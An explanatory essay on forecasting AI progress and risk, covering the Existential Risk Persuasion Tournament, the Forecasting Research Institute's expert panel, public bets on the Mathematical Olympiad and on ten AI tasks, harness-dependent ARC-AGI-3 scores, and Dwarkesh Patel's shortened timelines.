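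A reciprocal score still measures agreement with other forecasters rather than accuracy. Two teams that overlook or exaggerate the same danger will both score well. In a dispute between camps, the choice of whose forecasts to predict could also decide who wins, since forecasters asked to predict a panel of skeptics would score better by giving low numbers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such measures a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they prove useful, for example by predicting checkable results. Even then, they say the gains might be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

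### Four months of persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from which it later recruited skeptics for its adversarial collaboration. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers rewarded both accurate predictions and written explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate.

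The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument.

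They say this is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed than if they were good Bayesians carefully weighing weak evidence about the future. Participants may have felt freer to look for confirmation on questions where no result would embarrass them. Two findings fit this explanation. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where someone would soon check them. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

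Both findings also have more innocent explanations. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Someone whose colleagues all worry about AI may overestimate how common the worry is without any wishful or fearful thinking. The lack of feedback also applied equally to both sides, since nobody could refute a superforecaster's low estimate for 2100 either. The explanation may be correct, but then it should make people suspicious of long-run forecasts in general, not only the high ones.

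### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Participants submitted their last forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI progress then surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group gave to four outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

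| Result | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5 | 20.1 | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

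Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

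The groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

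The Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate participants were not consistently on either side, so the result doesn't support the skeptics, although people sometimes assume it does when they cite superforecasters' low estimates.

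### Sixty-five to one

It is tempting to get more out of the AI results than this. If the four results were independent, one could multiply the ratios in the table:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

The experts gave the whole set of results a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the superforecasters gave it about 0.003 percent. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI better should now favor the experts by 65 to 1.

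This greatly overstates the evidence because the results were not independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, and two of them measured mathematical skill. Suppose, as an extreme case, that fast improvement makes all four results certain and slow improvement makes them all impossible. If experts give fast improvement a 20 percent chance and superforecasters give it 8 percent, the ratio is 2.5 for any one result and still 2.5 for all four together, because after the first result the others add no information. The real ratio is probably between something like 2.5 and 65.

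The calculation also uses only questions on which AI did better than people expected. A fair comparison of the two groups as forecasters would include the questions on hydrogen and carbon capture, where the superforecasters came closer.

Even a ratio of 65 would be weak evidence about the risk of extinction by 2100. It would favor the experts' view of how fast AI improves, but the risk also depends on whether advanced AI would try to harm people, whether it could, and whether anyone would stop it. The results should therefore matter to a skeptic who thought extinction unlikely because AI would improve slowly, but they should barely move one who shares the superforecasters' doubt that AI could kill everyone.

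More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. Using Bostrom as the judge avoids the need to define AGI, but the answer then depends partly on how he uses the term.

### A standing panel of experts

A single tournament records what people thought at one time, a serious limitation in a field that changes this fast. In June 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median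 of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their forecasts in writing.

Across the panel's questions that allowed this breakdown, 51 percent of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and 49 percent from each expert's own uncertainty. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, so the disagreement is mostly within professions. On one question, the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts said more than 81 percent and another quarter said less than 30. AI solved one of these problems within a year of the report.

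#### A vote share is not a probability

A dispute over one of the panel's first questions shows how easily people can misread a forecast. The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each one as the best match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. Murphy and colleagues at first reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of a world that best matched that scenario.

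Critics objected that the question had asked about vote shares, which can differ from the probability of winning. A pollster who predicts that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, suppose one expert is sure that 2030 will be a borderline case, which 23 percent of panelists will call rapid. Another thinks there is a 23 percent chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. If both report the average share they expect, both answer 23 percent, but the first thinks rapid progress has no chance of winning the vote, while the second thinks it has a 23 percent chance.

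A member of the research team replied that asking about the panel's future judgment lets researchers reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it does not justify reporting the answer as a probability. The Institute revised the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Another objection concerned the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow-progress scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One critic thought this was close to AGI, while some panelists thought AI had reached the slow scenario by 2025. People who disagree that much about the present can give the same forecast and mean different things by it.

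#### The 2026 forecasts

The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked for the probability that more than half the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This question also relies on a vote, but the answer is a real probability because it is the chance that the vote will pass a threshold. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the professionals' cost.

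The median expert put the probability at 80 percent and, assuming it happens, gave a median date of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The assumption matters. If there is an 80 percent chance that it happens at all, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent. By 2039 it is about 20 percent. (These figures combine two medians, so they are approximate.)

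Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date, 2047, although in 2022 they had expected AI progress to come later than experts did. They had also changed their minds more since summer 2025. On a ten-point scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, superforecasters who answered both times raised their average rating by 0.39 points and experts raised theirs by 0.20. The most common top choice among superforecasters went from a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to a "technology of the century", like electricity. Still, three-quarters of all participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

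Some forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey ended. The panel predicted what length of software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

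The ninth survey, in May and June, asked how much the pace of AI progress should affect estimates of the danger. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. If someone accepts both figures, ignores scenarios in between, and raises their probability of rapid progress from 20 to 60 percent, their estimate of the risk should rise from 3.6 to 6.8 percent. A large surprise about the speed of AI would therefore roughly double their estimate, far less than the factor of 65 that the test results seemed to imply.

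### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are both concerned about AI, but they have long disagreed about whether it will advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. In late 2021 they looked for a prediction on which their views differed. Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky would win only if the world ended first, so it was hard to say when he could collect.

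Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, as the subject of their bet. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano put the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by the 2025 contest at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more.

Christiano also wrote that if he lost, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25 to about 40 percent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to about 50 percent. Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, meaning that he had given the result twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his forecast of 92 percent for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84. One commenter thought even a factor of two was too much, since neither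 man had spent long on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-level scores. The outcome of the bet was still open to some dispute, because the two had talked at different times about an AI built before the contest and about the capability existing by the end of the year. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market based on the bet, Christiano said he hoped to use the stricter version. The market eventually resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

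Yudkowsky had told Manifold users that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up. They don't seem to have published such an account. Another commenter admitted losing track of which views had produced the disagreement. The bet has a clear winner, but apart from the updates Christiano promised in advance, there is little evidence of what either man learned from it.

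How much people learn from a result also depends on when they last updated. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that some results might generate hype without revealing anything new, because a Google system had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. Afterward, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that AI had already been performing at about this level. This is compatible with Christiano's promise of a large update, because the gold medal was surprising by the expectations of 2022, but earlier results had gradually removed most of that surprise by 2025.

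### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on a more ambitious test. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, the bet makes financial sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI's chance of succeeding is at least about 91 percent (20,000/22,000). In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning. Losing would cost him little, though, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the result affects only the choice of charity.

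The tasks range from things ordinary adults can do to things almost nobody can:

- follow a new film and a new novel, and answer questions about plot and motives
- write accurate biographies and obituaries, and legal briefs with no invented cases
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- write Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help
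- make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery with little or no human help
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

They agreed that completing eight of these tasks would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide the outcome, with wide discretion. They have since clarified that the obituaries must match those in *The New York Times* in length and quality, and that the proof task means converting 20 papers out of 20, using only results that existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics already contain or that need limited further reading.

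With a year to go, the judges haven't ruled, but the mathematical tasks look much easier than they did. In November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is strong evidence that AI can handle long formal proofs, though the task is to translate proofs written by other people. The judges would also have to decide whether a proof counts as a "paradigm-shifting" discovery and whether Alpoge's part in it was small enough.

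Video games are less certain. In November 2026, Patel still cited how quickly people master new games as a key difference between them and AI. The books and screenplays may decide the bet, because Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win. If the judges don't think AI's writing deserves a Pulitzer or an Oscar, AI will have to succeed at everything else.

Marcus expected slow progress at first. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. When Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus cited the tasks in his reply, as the AGI Society notes.

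### One model, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests something close to the video game task. It puts an AI in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the AI has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

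The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used OpenAI's tools, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The table shows Astra's scores at different settings for how much it reasons before acting.

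| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | OpenAI's tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With OpenAI's tools, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score, and even its lowest score was far above its best in the standard harness. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as a fair comparison between companies, and the other setup as a test of what a model can do with the memory tools its maker designed for it. If two people had bet on whether Astra would pass 90 percent but hadn't specified a harness, both could have claimed to win.

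The foundation had also wrongly predicted, before the launch, that AI would need substantially more moves than people even in games it could solve. To set a human baseline, it had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With OpenAI's tools, Astra used fewer moves than this median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation acknowledged the mistake and called the result a material milestone.

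When the foundation launched the benchmark, however, it said that even a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. That warning makes it hard to accuse the foundation of changing its criteria after the fact, but it also means the test could never have settled whether AGI had arrived. A low score would have been stronger evidence against AGI than a high score is for it, since the foundation thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games even in the standard harness.

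The test soon stopped being useful for comparing the best models. OpenAI's previous model scored 7.78 percent in July 2026. By mid-November, OpenAI's newest model had reached 100 percent and the best models from Google and Anthropic were above 97 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. A benchmark chosen for a bet may therefore be obsolete within months.

### Patel's change of mind

The tournament participants barely changed their views in four months of argument, while Dwarkesh Patel changed position in about three months. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel announced that it would probably come by 2030 and could come as early as 2027.

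Patel credits his debates, on and off the podcast, and several kinds of evidence. The most important was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics, from unreliable addition of four-digit numbers in 2023 to an Olympiad gold medal in 2025 and a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He also credits METR's report on Anthropic and figures published by the AI companies. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of internal coding agents over the summer from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 a day. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

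These figures are weaker evidence than the mathematics, where a proof is either correct or not, whoever publishes it. Spending on coding agents measures how much people use them rather than how much they achieve, and people can disagree about what counts as "leading" a piece of work.

The evidence changed Patel's mind because it addressed an important premise of the earlier view, that AI's weak ability to learn on the job would hold back AI research. Patel still thinks this weakness limits AI's usefulness. But AI's results in mathematics showed how far it could get without overcoming the weakness, at least on problems with checkable answers, and Patel thinks much of AI research consists of such problems.

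Patel's question was also easier than the tournament's hardest ones. It was about when AI will reach a certain level, and every new model provides evidence on that. The tournament's participants were deadlocked over a different kind of question, whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. Superforecasters also changed their views when the Institute's panel asked them about AI's impact. People seem to change their minds much more readily about the pace of AI than about its dangers.

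One announcement can't show how common such changes are, since people who revise their views have more reason to write about it than people who don't. But *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several others besides Patel who reconsidered their timelines after METR's report, including Christiano and the AI Futures Project, and notes that many skeptics remain.

A change of mind also doesn't show that the new view is right. Some tests will come soon, because Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil ended their conversation with Patel that November by making predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at games and laundry would surprise neither of them, so it would do little to narrow their disagreement. But if 2027 ends without superintelligence,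 Kokotajlo will have a reason to move toward Erdil's later dates, and if superintelligence arrives by then, Erdil will have been wrong by more than a decade.
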